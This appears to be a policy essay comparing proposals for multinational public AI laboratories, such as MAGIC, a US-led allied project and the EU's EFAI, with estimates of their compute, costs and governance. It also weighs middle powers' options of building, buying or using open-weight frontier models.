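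The tiers are a clear way to decide what each ally gets for its money, but they do not settle who could stop a training run that some allies thought was dangerous. That question does not arise when countries buy a fighter jet. Belfield lists joint decision-making as one of the disadvantages to the United States of letting allies in.

Cost is one of his main reasons for including them anyway. He estimated that a training run in 2030 could use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. The data centre would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, and the total investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars. He sets no fixed budget, because he would start with a pilot project and let its results guide later spending. Allies would also gain access to chips. He proposes a separate agreement under which a country could import the most advanced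 chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI.

Belfield ranks his project against a private one and a purely national one on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoids violent conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
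| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project's ranks add up to 10 points and the other two's to 16 each, where fewer points are better. But the rankings are his own judgement, and he offers them only as a contribution to a debate. Feasibility also deserves more weight than each of the other six properties, because a project that never starts can't be safe or legitimate.

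The partnership would at first operate alongside private competition. After the pilot and a gradual increase in spending, his last two phases would bring in the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries.

### One laboratory and a worldwide ban

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would impose a monopoly from the beginning. They fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can outperform people at most kinds of work, could escape human control, with catastrophic results. They argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because it may already have become dangerous during training. Someone therefore has to watch every large training run and be ready to stop it, which they think requires a single laboratory and a ban on such runs everywhere else.

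They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition. Member states would order cloud companies to block anything larger and would check that other members were doing the same. They would also keep advanced chips away from countries that refused to join. The limit was strict even in 2023, since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Belfield, or 20 times the limit. His own compute threshold is 100 times higher than theirs and leads to extra scrutiny instead of a ban.

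The limit would have to fall as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to drop to about 3 × 10²² after five years to have the same effect. Inspectors would then have many more companies and universities to watch. Several open-weight models have also passed the original limit since 2023, and governments could not recall every copy, even with a treaty.

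Researchers at the laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe, and move on only if they succeeded. The site would be among the most secure on Earth, with its sensitive systems cut off from the internet. Staff would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for leaking secrets and could not take similar jobs afterwards. As evidence that large projects can keep secrets, the proposal cites the wartime Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, but it does not mention that Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the bomb.

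Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several research groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. They also admit that publishing a safer method could be risky, because other developers might use it to make existing models more powerful.

Under the proposal, any country could join. Powerful states such as the United States and China might champion the treaty, and Singapore is a possible site because it has good relations with both. All members would enforce the ban and share the benefits, which might at first be scientific results such as new medicines. Only a small group of vetted researchers would see the most advanced work.

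The paper gives no budget, voting rule or formula for sharing the benefits. It explicitly sets aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban, though it suggests that the United States and a few others could begin with national bans. It points to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those chemicals had a safer substitute, but frontier AI has none yet, and finding one would be the laboratory's job.

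### How the designs differ

| | European CERN for AI | Public AI Company | Middle-power partnership | US-led partnership | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trustworthy AI and a stronger European economy | Sell competitive models for public benefit | Guaranteed access and independence | Develop frontier AI safely, ahead of adversaries | Prevent a catastrophe |
| Members | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Middle powers, through firms or laboratories | Middle powers, not yet named | United States, allies and Western companies | Any state that signs |
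| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | $150,000 of computing for a trial; no total | No total; members may contribute in kind | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars, guided by a pilot | No budget |
| Who decides | Board of states, with votes partly by payment | Company managers; legal form open | Managers under state oversight; voting rule open | United States leads; allies in tiers | Treaty members; voting rule open |
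| Results | Published, licensed or kept in-house, depending on risk | National entities own adapted models | Founders decide; licensing likely | Access depends on tier | Secret research, shared benefits |
| Rivals | Continue | Continue | Continue | Join over time | Banned above the limit |

The authors all think that frontier AI needs more computing than most organisations can afford, and that access to chips is crucial. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them have worked together. Belfield, Bengio and Diane Coyle, who co-wrote the Public AI Company proposal, all contributed to the paper by Sastry and colleagues. Belfield also commented on the European design, and Bengio commented on the Public AI Company proposal.

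The designs differ most in whether they aim to catch up with the leading companies or to restrain them. The European laboratory, the Public AI Company and the middle-power partnership mainly aim to catch up, MAGIC aims to restrain, and the US-led partnership aims to do some of each. If MAGIC stopped training for five years because its researchers could not prove their models safe, it would be working as intended, whereas a Public AI Company that did the same would fail because it would lose its customers.

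A shared laboratory's purpose also affects who has to join. The Public AI Company can start with two laboratories, and others can join later. A ban on large training runs fails if even one country with enough chips doesn't join, so MAGIC needs both China and the United States. The US-led partnership would exclude China and would have to rely on chip controls until it could reach an agreement with it.

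None of the proposals calls for publishing everything, as CERN does. Proponents who want to catch up have to weigh openness against income and security, and the European laboratory would become more closed as its models became more dangerous. MAGIC would be secret from the start, so the public would have to take the laboratory's word that its systems were safe unless the treaty gave independent inspectors access to them.

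The European laboratory, the Public AI Company and the middle-power partnership would operate alongside private AI companies, so they need only money and their members' consent, though all three would still depend on American chips. MAGIC would replace the private market immediately and the US-led partnership would replace it gradually, so both also need power over companies that would rather keep developing frontier AI.

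## What have governments built so far?

No government has built anything like the five proposed laboratories. European states do run public supercomputers that AI developers can use, and since February 2025 they have announced several larger schemes. The announcements mix funding targets, signed funding commitments, and equipment that already works. The table separates these three categories for the main European schemes as of early December 2026.

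| Scheme | Promised | Signed or awarded | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputers and AI factories | €10 billion for AI factories | Includes €387.8 million for LUMI-AI, a machine due in late 2027 | Eleven supercomputers |
| Gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money | Awards due by early 2027 | None |
| EUROPA | An open model with over 400 billion parameters | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | Uses existing machines |
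| RAISE | A European network for AI in science | €107 million for a pilot | Pilot only |
| European Future AI Initiative | Over €1 billion; states are considering 100 million GPU-hours a year | Private partners have pledged €800 million | None; start planned for 2027 |

### InvestAI and the gigafactories

Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The programme was supposed to bring €200 billion into European AI, including €20 billion for four gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. She called it a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" (quoted in Evertiq, *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development*, 2025).

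TechTarget's *The €200B gamble* attributes €150 billion of InvestAI's €200 billion to more than 60 companies and €50 billion to the EU. The first public contributions were to come from existing EU programmes, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*. Some of the companies would presumably have built data centres in Europe anyway, so the total is a poor measure of how much extra spending InvestAI caused.

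The gigafactory plan grew from four sites to five and then to seven, but it fell behind schedule. In December 2025 the Commission expected to invite bids in January or February, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence 'gigafactories' reality*. It did not invite them until 30 July 2026.

The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* describes a scheme in which companies, investors and public bodies bid together, and EuroHPC and the eighteen participating states buy computing time from the winners. Up to four projects can each get as much as €500 million from the EU, and up to three others can each get as much as €1 billion. If all seven received the maximum, the EU would pay €5 billion, and member states would presumably supply the other half of the €10 billion. Only €1 billion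 of the EU's share is for the first of two phases.

Bidding closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. It had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest by June 2025. Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* (2026) names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, among the contenders. Chancellor Merz wants one of the sites for Germany (UA.News' *Germany plans to quadruple AI capacity by 2030*). Winners must begin operating within 18 months of signing a contract, so a site contracted in late 2027 might not open until 2029.

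A December 2025 agreement between the European Commission and the European Investment Bank requires Europeans to lead each gigafactory consortium, as summarised in Open Future's *Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) on AI Gigafactories* (2025). Most of the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but these letters would not protect a gigafactory from American export controls.

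The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares the whole package with the more than $600 billion that large American technology companies planned to spend on data centres in 2026, about 20 times as much. Since Europe would spend its €30 billion over several years, the gap in annual spending is even wider.

Europe's existing machines are more modest. EuroHPC has eleven supercomputers, four of them among the world's twenty most powerful, according to French officials cited in ABC Color's *Macron reunirá a líderes europeos y tecnológicos para acelerar soberanía digital* (2026). Nineteen AI factories, support centres built around such machines, help companies and researchers use them. The next large addition is LUMI-AI in Finland. AMD claims it will have up to ten times the AI capacity of its predecessor, according to Lilly's *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power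 Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (2026).

### EUROPA and RAISE

In February 2026 the European Commission opened a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, to build a large European model. Four months later it picked a single winner, a consortium called EUROPA led by the Italian company Domyn. The consortium has to produce an openly available model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*).

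The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. Domyn can also use its own cluster of 5,760 recent Nvidia chips, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*. The public share is almost certainly smaller, because EuroHPC would need about 230,000 comparable chips for 2.5% of its capacity to equal Domyn's cluster. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000, and most of the others are much smaller and older.

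A high parameter count does not guarantee a leading model. The American company Meta published an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken it. EUROPA's coverage of small languages is more distinctive than its size. A hospital in Malta or a ministry in Lithuania could run the model on its own computers, and no foreign supplier could cut it off.

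The newsletter writer aicentral, in *Sovereign Compute*, objects that the Commission has no fallback if its only winner fails. That is a fair criticism of the competition, though Europe has other developers. The French company Mistral, for example, has a new data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips and $830 million in debt financing, according to the same newsletter.

RAISE, short for Resource for AI Science in Europe, grew out of the European AI Research Council that von der Leyen promised in 2024. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from the EU's research budget, less than a tenth of what CERN's members pay in a year. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that connects existing laboratories and helps scientists get computing, data and training. It isn't a frontier laboratory, though it could support one. Its main purpose is to improve AI for science and help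 researchers in fields such as medicine use it.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the project closest to a shared AI laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. They plan to pool public computing and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

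The laboratory is for research that needs more resources than a university team has but is too far from a product for most investors. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* lists its research topics as models of the physical world, new ways for machines to learn, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. A model of the physical world might predict what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls one out. The founders are focusing mainly on what comes after today's language models, which makes sense if the leading companies are all pursuing similar approaches to one another.

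A similar plan, the European Frontier AI initiative, may have been an earlier version of the project. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes plans for a non-profit laboratory with some of the same research priorities. The think tank Centre for Future Generations analyses the plan in *Frontier AI Initiative* and argues that non-profit status would shield researchers from the commercial pressure to "release or perish". Companies could take over promising work once private investors were willing to pay for it.

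EFAI's founders want two separate bodies, a consortium of states and a laboratory. The states would form a European digital infrastructure consortium, or EDIC, a legal form that lets three or more EU members run a digital project together. The consortium would pool its members' computing time and own the laboratory, a non-profit European company that would hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. Other states could join the consortium later. The Commission has no vote in an EDIC, but it can veto decisions about work that an EU programme funds.

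An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's director, first research themes and rules for sharing public computing. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network, Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, and Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Once the laboratory opens, its management will pick the first programmes, which should make it easier to fund the best teams than if each state could claim a share. The founders have not said whether they will apply a fair-return rule.

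The founders value the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, of which private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. The partners named so far are AMD and Schwarz Digits. Their contribution includes money, computing time and help from engineers, but the announcement does not give a figure for each. A contribution in kind can cost the giver much less than its stated value. For example, a cloud company that values idle computing time at its normal price can pledge €100 million while giving up very little income.

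The partners also have something to gain. AMD is trying to win customers from Nvidia, and researchers who write software for AMD's chips may keep buying them. The states' consortium would own the laboratory, so the companies would not control it through shares. But a laboratory that gets most of its resources from a few companies would find it hard to ignore them, especially when the pledges come up for renewal.

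The seven states are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. That is equivalent to running about 11,400 processors continuously, roughly half as many as JUPITER has. The states have not said which machines they would use or how they would split the hours. An equal split would give about 1,600 processors in each country, which would suit many separate experiments better than one large training run. Unless the states buy new machines, other scientists who use the existing ones will also have fewer hours.

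The announced total probably leaves out much of this computing. At $1.50 an hour, the rate budgeted for the Public AI Company's trial, 500 million hours would be worth $750 million, but the announced €1 billion includes only a little over €200 million besides the private pledge.

The founders promise open science and also hope to create start-ups from the results. These aims can conflict, because a start-up may be worth more to investors if nobody else can use its model. The founders have not set licences for publications, models or parameters. Celera's restrictions on genome data are a reason to set them before the laboratory has anything valuable to license.

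EFAI is supposed to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, when the organisers also plan to announce more contributors. Teleborsa's *Tech Creators, a Parigi la roadmap Ue per l'AI industriale* (2026) gives the end of 2026, which seems unlikely. Before work begins, the founders have to create both legal bodies, hire a director and reserve computing capacity. Each state also has to decide what it will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*, and complete its own approval procedures. Polish deputy minister Dariusz Standerski wants the next AI breakthroughs to be both made and used in Europe (Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*). So far, the seven governments have agreed on a plan for a laboratory and found some companies willing to help pay for it.

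### What companies announced at the same summit

The seven states launched EFAI at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris, where eight large European companies (Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) presented their own projects. These projects are separate from the laboratory.

Mistral and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, plan to build computing capacity for training and running advanced models. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML want to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)). Private investors would fund their chip design centre, which aims to produce its first designs by 2028. Mistral wants one gigawatt of computing capacity in Europe by 2030, according to HeadTopics' *Industrie*, a summary of a Handelsblatt report.

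The companies estimate that their projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's economy between 2030 and 2035. They have not broken down this estimate by company or said how much they will invest (Libnanews, *IA industrielle : huit groupes européens veulent concevoir leurs propres puces*), and the funding plans are not final (TechCentral.ie, *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*). Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total.

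The eight companies could afford to do a lot, since together they spend about €40 billion a year on research and development, according to Teleborsa. The private pledge to EFAI averages €160 million a year, or 0.4% of that spending. None of the eight is among the partners named so far.

Political leaders at the summit disagreed about how much frontier models matter. Von der Leyen admitted that Europe had fallen behind in large models. RTVE's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and European developers, including British ones, two. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, wanted Europeans to stop lamenting this and concentrate on using AI in industry. French officials think Europe can both build large models and use AI in industry.

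In their joint declaration, the leaders try to satisfy everyone by calling for a European "hyperscaler" (a company with data centres large enough to compete with the American and Chinese giants), chip design and industrial AI. ABC Color's *Europa se fija 5 proyectos de acelerón tecnológico* (2026) also reports Macron's support for a €50 billion technology fund, which the Commission is still setting up.

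Nineteen EU states have signed a manifesto for a separate joint project to subsidise industrial AI, covering open models, computing and applications, with Germany as coordinator (Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata*). In such projects, each state normally pays its own companies, subject to the Commission's approval. This arrangement resembles fair return, so it suits separate products better than one large model.

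### How much of this resembles CERN?

None of the European schemes has more than a few of the six features that Hoos and Irgens think made CERN work.

| CERN's feature | Gigafactories | EUROPA | RAISE | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International treaty | No, contracts | No, a competition prize | No, an EU programme | No, a consortium under EU law |
| Independent of industry and the Commission, with only public money | No | No, a company leads | Public money, but the Commission runs the pilot | No, companies supply most of the resources |
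| One scientific and one political delegate per member | No | No | No | Not planned so far; scientists advise separately |
| Large, stable, long-term funding | Large, but not permanent | One year of computing | Small pilot | Five-year pledge |
| Talent, money and equipment in one place | Up to seven projects | Partners in several countries | Virtual | One laboratory, with computing probably spread out |
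| Scientists come from all members and take knowledge home | They mainly provide computing | Partly, through an open model | Partly, through its network | Likely, but licences undecided |

EFAI comes closest to CERN because several states would own a laboratory with its own researchers. Its founders have traded some of CERN's stability for speed, which is reasonable in a field where models become outdated within months. CERN took nearly five years to set up, while EFAI's founders hope to start work about six months after the launch. But a convention binds CERN's members to keep paying, whereas EFAI's private partners have promised only five years of funding and its member states have not yet promised anything specific.

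The gigafactories are commercial data centres with governments as early customers, so they are much less like CERN than von der Leyen suggested when she compared the two in 2025. This arrangement may be a good way to get computing built, but it gives governments a say in what companies train there only if the contracts provide for one.

### Outside the European Union

The largest American public effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories and use them to train AI for research. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations the following month, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. It has also announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000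 chips, about as many as one European gigafactory was supposed to have. The mission helps scientists use AI and gives companies another customer, but it does not pool money with other countries or replace the private laboratories.

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, along with details of its training data and methods. It was well behind the frontier from the start, but it shows that public institutions can build a large model and share nearly everything about it.

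Britain opened the £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025. Its 5,448 Nvidia chips could provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year if they ran continuously. That is almost half the annual computing that EFAI's seven members are considering, though many research projects share the machine.

In 2024 Canada announced a C$2 billion computing strategy to fund both public machines and private projects. It also promised up to C$240 million to help Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, buy computing power. Cohere acquired Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026, according to aicentral. The acquisition combined AI companies from two middle powers before their governments had founded a joint laboratory.

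Japan has subsidised computing for selected model developers since 2024 through a programme called GENIAC. South Korea went further and held a competition. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build Korean models, gave them computing and other support, and planned to test them about every six months until two remained. The models were meant to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company, and then reopened the competition for another team. This is close to the parallel approach that Nelson described for uncertain research. A single government could take this approach without asking other states to accept the loss of their national team.

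Joint programmes between these countries are much smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon, Anthropic and other partners. It began with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. That would pay for less than 1% of the training run projected for 2028, but this kind of safety research can be useful without as much computing power as the leading companies have.

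## Could a consortium reach the frontier, and does it need to?

The programmes governments have funded so far are too small to produce a leading general-purpose model. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers could build one together, and rate the proposed partnership against three other strategies.

| Strategy | Near the frontier? | Protects independence? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
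| Import closed models | Partly: several months behind, and suppliers can restrict access | No: suppliers can refuse service | Yes at first, but dependence has a cost later |
| Adopt open-weight models | No: more than six months behind | Partly: some foreign dependence remains | Yes |
| Back national champions | Partly: behind, with scattered efforts | Partly: may need foreign owners | No: each country pays for the same infrastructure |
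| Join a multinational partnership | Yes, through pooled resources | Yes, through joint control | Yes, through shared costs |

The partnership comes out best partly because it does not exist yet, so nobody has seen its faults. A government can also combine strategies, for example by buying an American model and keeping an open-weight one ready in case it loses access.

### Is there enough computing?

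In October 2025 the United States had AI chips equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI data in the memo by Abecassis and colleagues. China had the equivalent of 231,000. Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan together had 79,000.

The memo projects costs for 2028 by extrapolating from past trends. For training, it takes the roughly $480 million that xAI's Grok 4 cost in 2025, excluding staff, and multiplies by 2.4 each year to reach $6.6 billion. For the leading cluster, it takes the $3 billion of hardware for Grok 3 and multiplies by 1.9 each year to reach $20.6 billion. Epoch AI, which supplied the starting figures, advises caution in using them.

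Other forecasts in the memo's notes are mostly higher. Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with $1.15 billion on the memo's trend. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. But Belfield's ranges for 2028, $1–10 billion for a run and $10–100 billion for a cluster, include the memo's figures.

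The 100 million GPU-hours a year that EFAI's founders are considering would keep about 11,400 chips running without pause. Suppose these are H100s, which can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training uses 40% of this peak speed. In a year they would perform:

100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to a September 2025 forecasting question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. EFAI would therefore need about three and a half years to do that much computation. If the laboratory started in spring 2027, it would finish in late 2030, more than five years after xAI released Grok 4.

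Newer chips would shorten this. Nvidia's B200, one generation after the H100, is about 2.3 times as fast at the same kind of arithmetic. The table assumes every chip runs at 40% of its peak speed.

| Computing used | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| 11,400 H100s | 3.5 years |
| 11,400 B200s | 18 months |
| 11,400 B200s, with half their time kept for experiments | 3 years |
| All 79,000 H100 equivalents in the G7 outside the United States | 6 months |
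| One gigafactory with 100,000 B200s | 9 weeks |

Less precise arithmetic could at best halve these times. But a developer can't give all its computing power to a single run. It also needs chips for the experiments that show how to do the run, for further training afterward, and for the AI agents that now write much of its code.

Middle powers could therefore build a model of Grok 4's size with a single gigafactory. But the first gigafactory may not open until 2029, whereas Abecassis and colleagues counted on five by 2027. If costs keep growing 2.4 times a year, the leading training run in 2029 will cost about $16 billion, 33 times as much as Grok 4. If the computing grew by the same factor, one gigafactory of B200s would need nearly six years for the run, and seven would need about ten months if they had no other customers. Better chips would speed up the gigafactories, but would also let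 the leading companies buy more computing with the same money.

### The price of a serious attempt

Staying at the frontier costs more than a training run and a cluster. In *The Moonshot* (June 2026), Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a whole project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
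| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Rented computing until these are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, industry and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

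Leicht admits that he is not a chip expert and that his numbers could be far off. His hardware price of just under $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, looks reasonable, since Petropoulos and colleagues budget €80,000 in their European design. Some of his staff costs don't add up. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years at those rates would cost at most $4.8 billion.

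The number of chips matters much more. Buying the leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 at the memo's projected prices would cost a partnership about $40 billion, roughly a seventh of Leicht's hardware bill. Leicht assumes the project would need as much computing as one major American developer now plans to build. This may be too much for a laboratory with few customers at first, though he allows for that. The memo's figures are probably too low, because they leave out most of the research between one leading model and the next.

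Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Their combined economies produce about $25 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year would be about 0.5% of their output. For France alone it would be nearly 4%, roughly twice its defence budget. This supports the memo's claim that a single middle power would need something like a war economy to keep up. A large coalition could afford the project but would have to spend far more than any European government has proposed. The €30 billion that the EU hopes to raise for gigafactories, most of it private, is about 7% of Leicht's total.

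### Staff, speed and agreement

Abecassis and colleagues think that a partnership could "call home" leading researchers. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar either worked in or came from countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it would include someone who left France as a student and has spent a whole career in California. A researcher can also write highly cited papers without ever having run a large training job.

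Leicht would recruit mainly from the leading companies because their staff know unpublished methods. He calls such hiring "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to become less useful as companies tell each researcher less. He estimates that 3,000 technical staff would cost $40 billion, or about $3.3 million per person per year. Pay would be this high partly because the project could not offer shares in a fast-growing company. CERN employs almost as many people on a total annual budget of about $1.5 billion. Governments would have trouble defending multimillion-dollar salaries in a public laboratory, which is one reason to set the project up as a state-owned company.

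Slow procurement would also seriously hurt the project. The EU announced its gigafactories in February 2025 and will have taken about two years just to choose the winners. Governments can move faster in an emergency. Leicht cites Germany, which built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. A consortium could start sooner by renting a computing cluster, but this is expensive (Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus) and leaves the project dependent on the cluster's owner.

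The founders would then have to agree on funding. Brookings notes that every member state must approve the EU's long-term budget, and that new EU revenue also needs national ratification. The EU must start repaying its pandemic-era borrowing in 2028, although it will probably borrow again to do so. Brookings suggests a bond to fund strategic AI projects, but expects opponents to challenge its legal basis in court.

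Even after the members had agreed, Washington could try to split them, for example by offering one country data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their resources at the start and lose their stake if they leave. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Stricter exit terms would make such countries harder to persuade.

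Abecassis and colleagues hope that better methods will reduce the need for scale. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht thinks that a company with more computing power and more researchers would probably find a new method first. EFAI is still betting on new methods, which is a sensible use of a research budget but a poor plan for a government that needs a guaranteed supply of frontier AI by a particular date.

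Leicht estimates that a project with everything it needed might release a frontier model within about two years. He doesn't expect governments to pay for it.

### Bargaining for American models

Leicht prefers that middle powers buy frontier AI and give its suppliers a reason to keep selling. He described one version of this strategy to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. American developers don't have enough computing power to serve their users, so other countries could build data centres for them and ask in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, on terms at least as good as those for American businesses. Researchers at Forethought also want equal commercial terms, and think access would do more than anything else to help middle powers keep their economic and military weight.

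Leaving the cost of training to others makes economic sense, because a country can then spend its own money on putting the models to use. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI for their governments and economies. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a stronger version, in which a state commits fully to American or Chinese AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs.

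In another essay, *Alliance Engine*, Leicht extends the bargain to manufacturing. American developers would supply the models, and European firms the factory data and expertise. The economist Cristina Caffarra attacks this plan in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). According to her summary, Leicht wants governments to encourage joint ventures, and thinks each side would need the other too much to break the deal. She calls the result "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory".

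Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, expects Europe to lose because its factories will come to depend on their AI suppliers. Each side's share of the profit depends on what it could do without the other. Before a factory adopts a model, it can choose another supplier. Once it has connected the model to its machines, contracts and trade secrets, switching becomes very expensive, and the supplier can demand better terms. She thinks no contract can prevent this for long. She also thinks Europe made the same mistake when its businesses came to depend on American search engines and app stores.

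An example shows where she and Leicht differ. Suppose a factory and an AI developer can earn 100 together. Each gets what it could earn without the other, and they split the rest equally.

| Situation | Factory alone | Developer alone | Factory's share | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they start | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Only the factory is locked in | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| Both are locked in | 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |

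Caffarra expects the second row and Leicht hopes for the third. Caffarra's view seems more realistic for a single factory, because the developer has thousands of other customers. Leicht's is more plausible for a whole continent that hosts many of the developer's data centres. But Caffarra goes too far when she writes that long-term contracts are "almost never enforceable", since companies rely on them all the time. The European AI industry she wants would face the same problem with its chip supplier.

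Competition between American developers gives a buyer some protection, because the buyer can threaten to switch, but it doesn't protect anyone against the US government, which can restrict all of the developers, as it restricted Anthropic in June 2026. Leicht concluded that no economic incentive really binds the current administration. That is a serious objection to his own preferred strategy, though he still considers the strategy the best hedge available.

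### Following with open-weight models

A country that downloads an open-weight model gets most of the benefit of someone else's training run at very little cost, and it can adapt its copy to private data. Caffarra reports that open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, have narrowed the gap with the leading American models and that many European businesses now use them.

Such a model helps even a country that mostly buys American AI. Suppose the factory in the bargaining example keeps an open-weight replacement ready, so it could earn 30 alone instead of 10. If the developer is not locked in, the factory's share rises from 45 to 55. The replacement therefore pays for itself if keeping it ready costs less than 10, even if the factory never uses it.

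Abecassis and colleagues accept that models behind the frontier may be enough for many commercial uses, but they give four reasons against relying on them. First, licences can restrict how a country uses a model. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military uses. Second, governments may stop developers from publishing models that could help someone make weapons. Third, training is so expensive, and serving each extra user so cheap, that a few leaders may capture most of the market. Fourth, a country that uses older models throughout its economy becomes less productive, while the leaders earn more to invest in the next generation.

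The most convincing of these arguments is the danger that publication will stop. A country would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind every month. The argument about market power is weaker, because prices have fallen and the lead has changed hands in 2026. The memo is inconsistent about the size of the gap. Its table puts open models more than six months behind, while its discussion of followers mentions a lag of only three months for some abilities.

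The economic cost of a lag depends on how quickly businesses adopt new models. Suppose AI raises productivity by 1% a year, and the economies of the EU, Canada and Australia are always six months behind the frontier. They would lose about 0.5% of output a year, or $125 billion, the same as the annual cost of Leicht's project. But this estimate assumes that every business would otherwise use the newest model immediately. If most take two years to adopt a model, faster adoption would be worth more than a newer model. A consortium would also recover the loss only if it reached the frontier.

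A short lag matters more for national security. When Reed asked why an American lead would be so bad for France or England, Leicht responded by asking what a state could do with a lead of two to six months "on all the secrets of the world".

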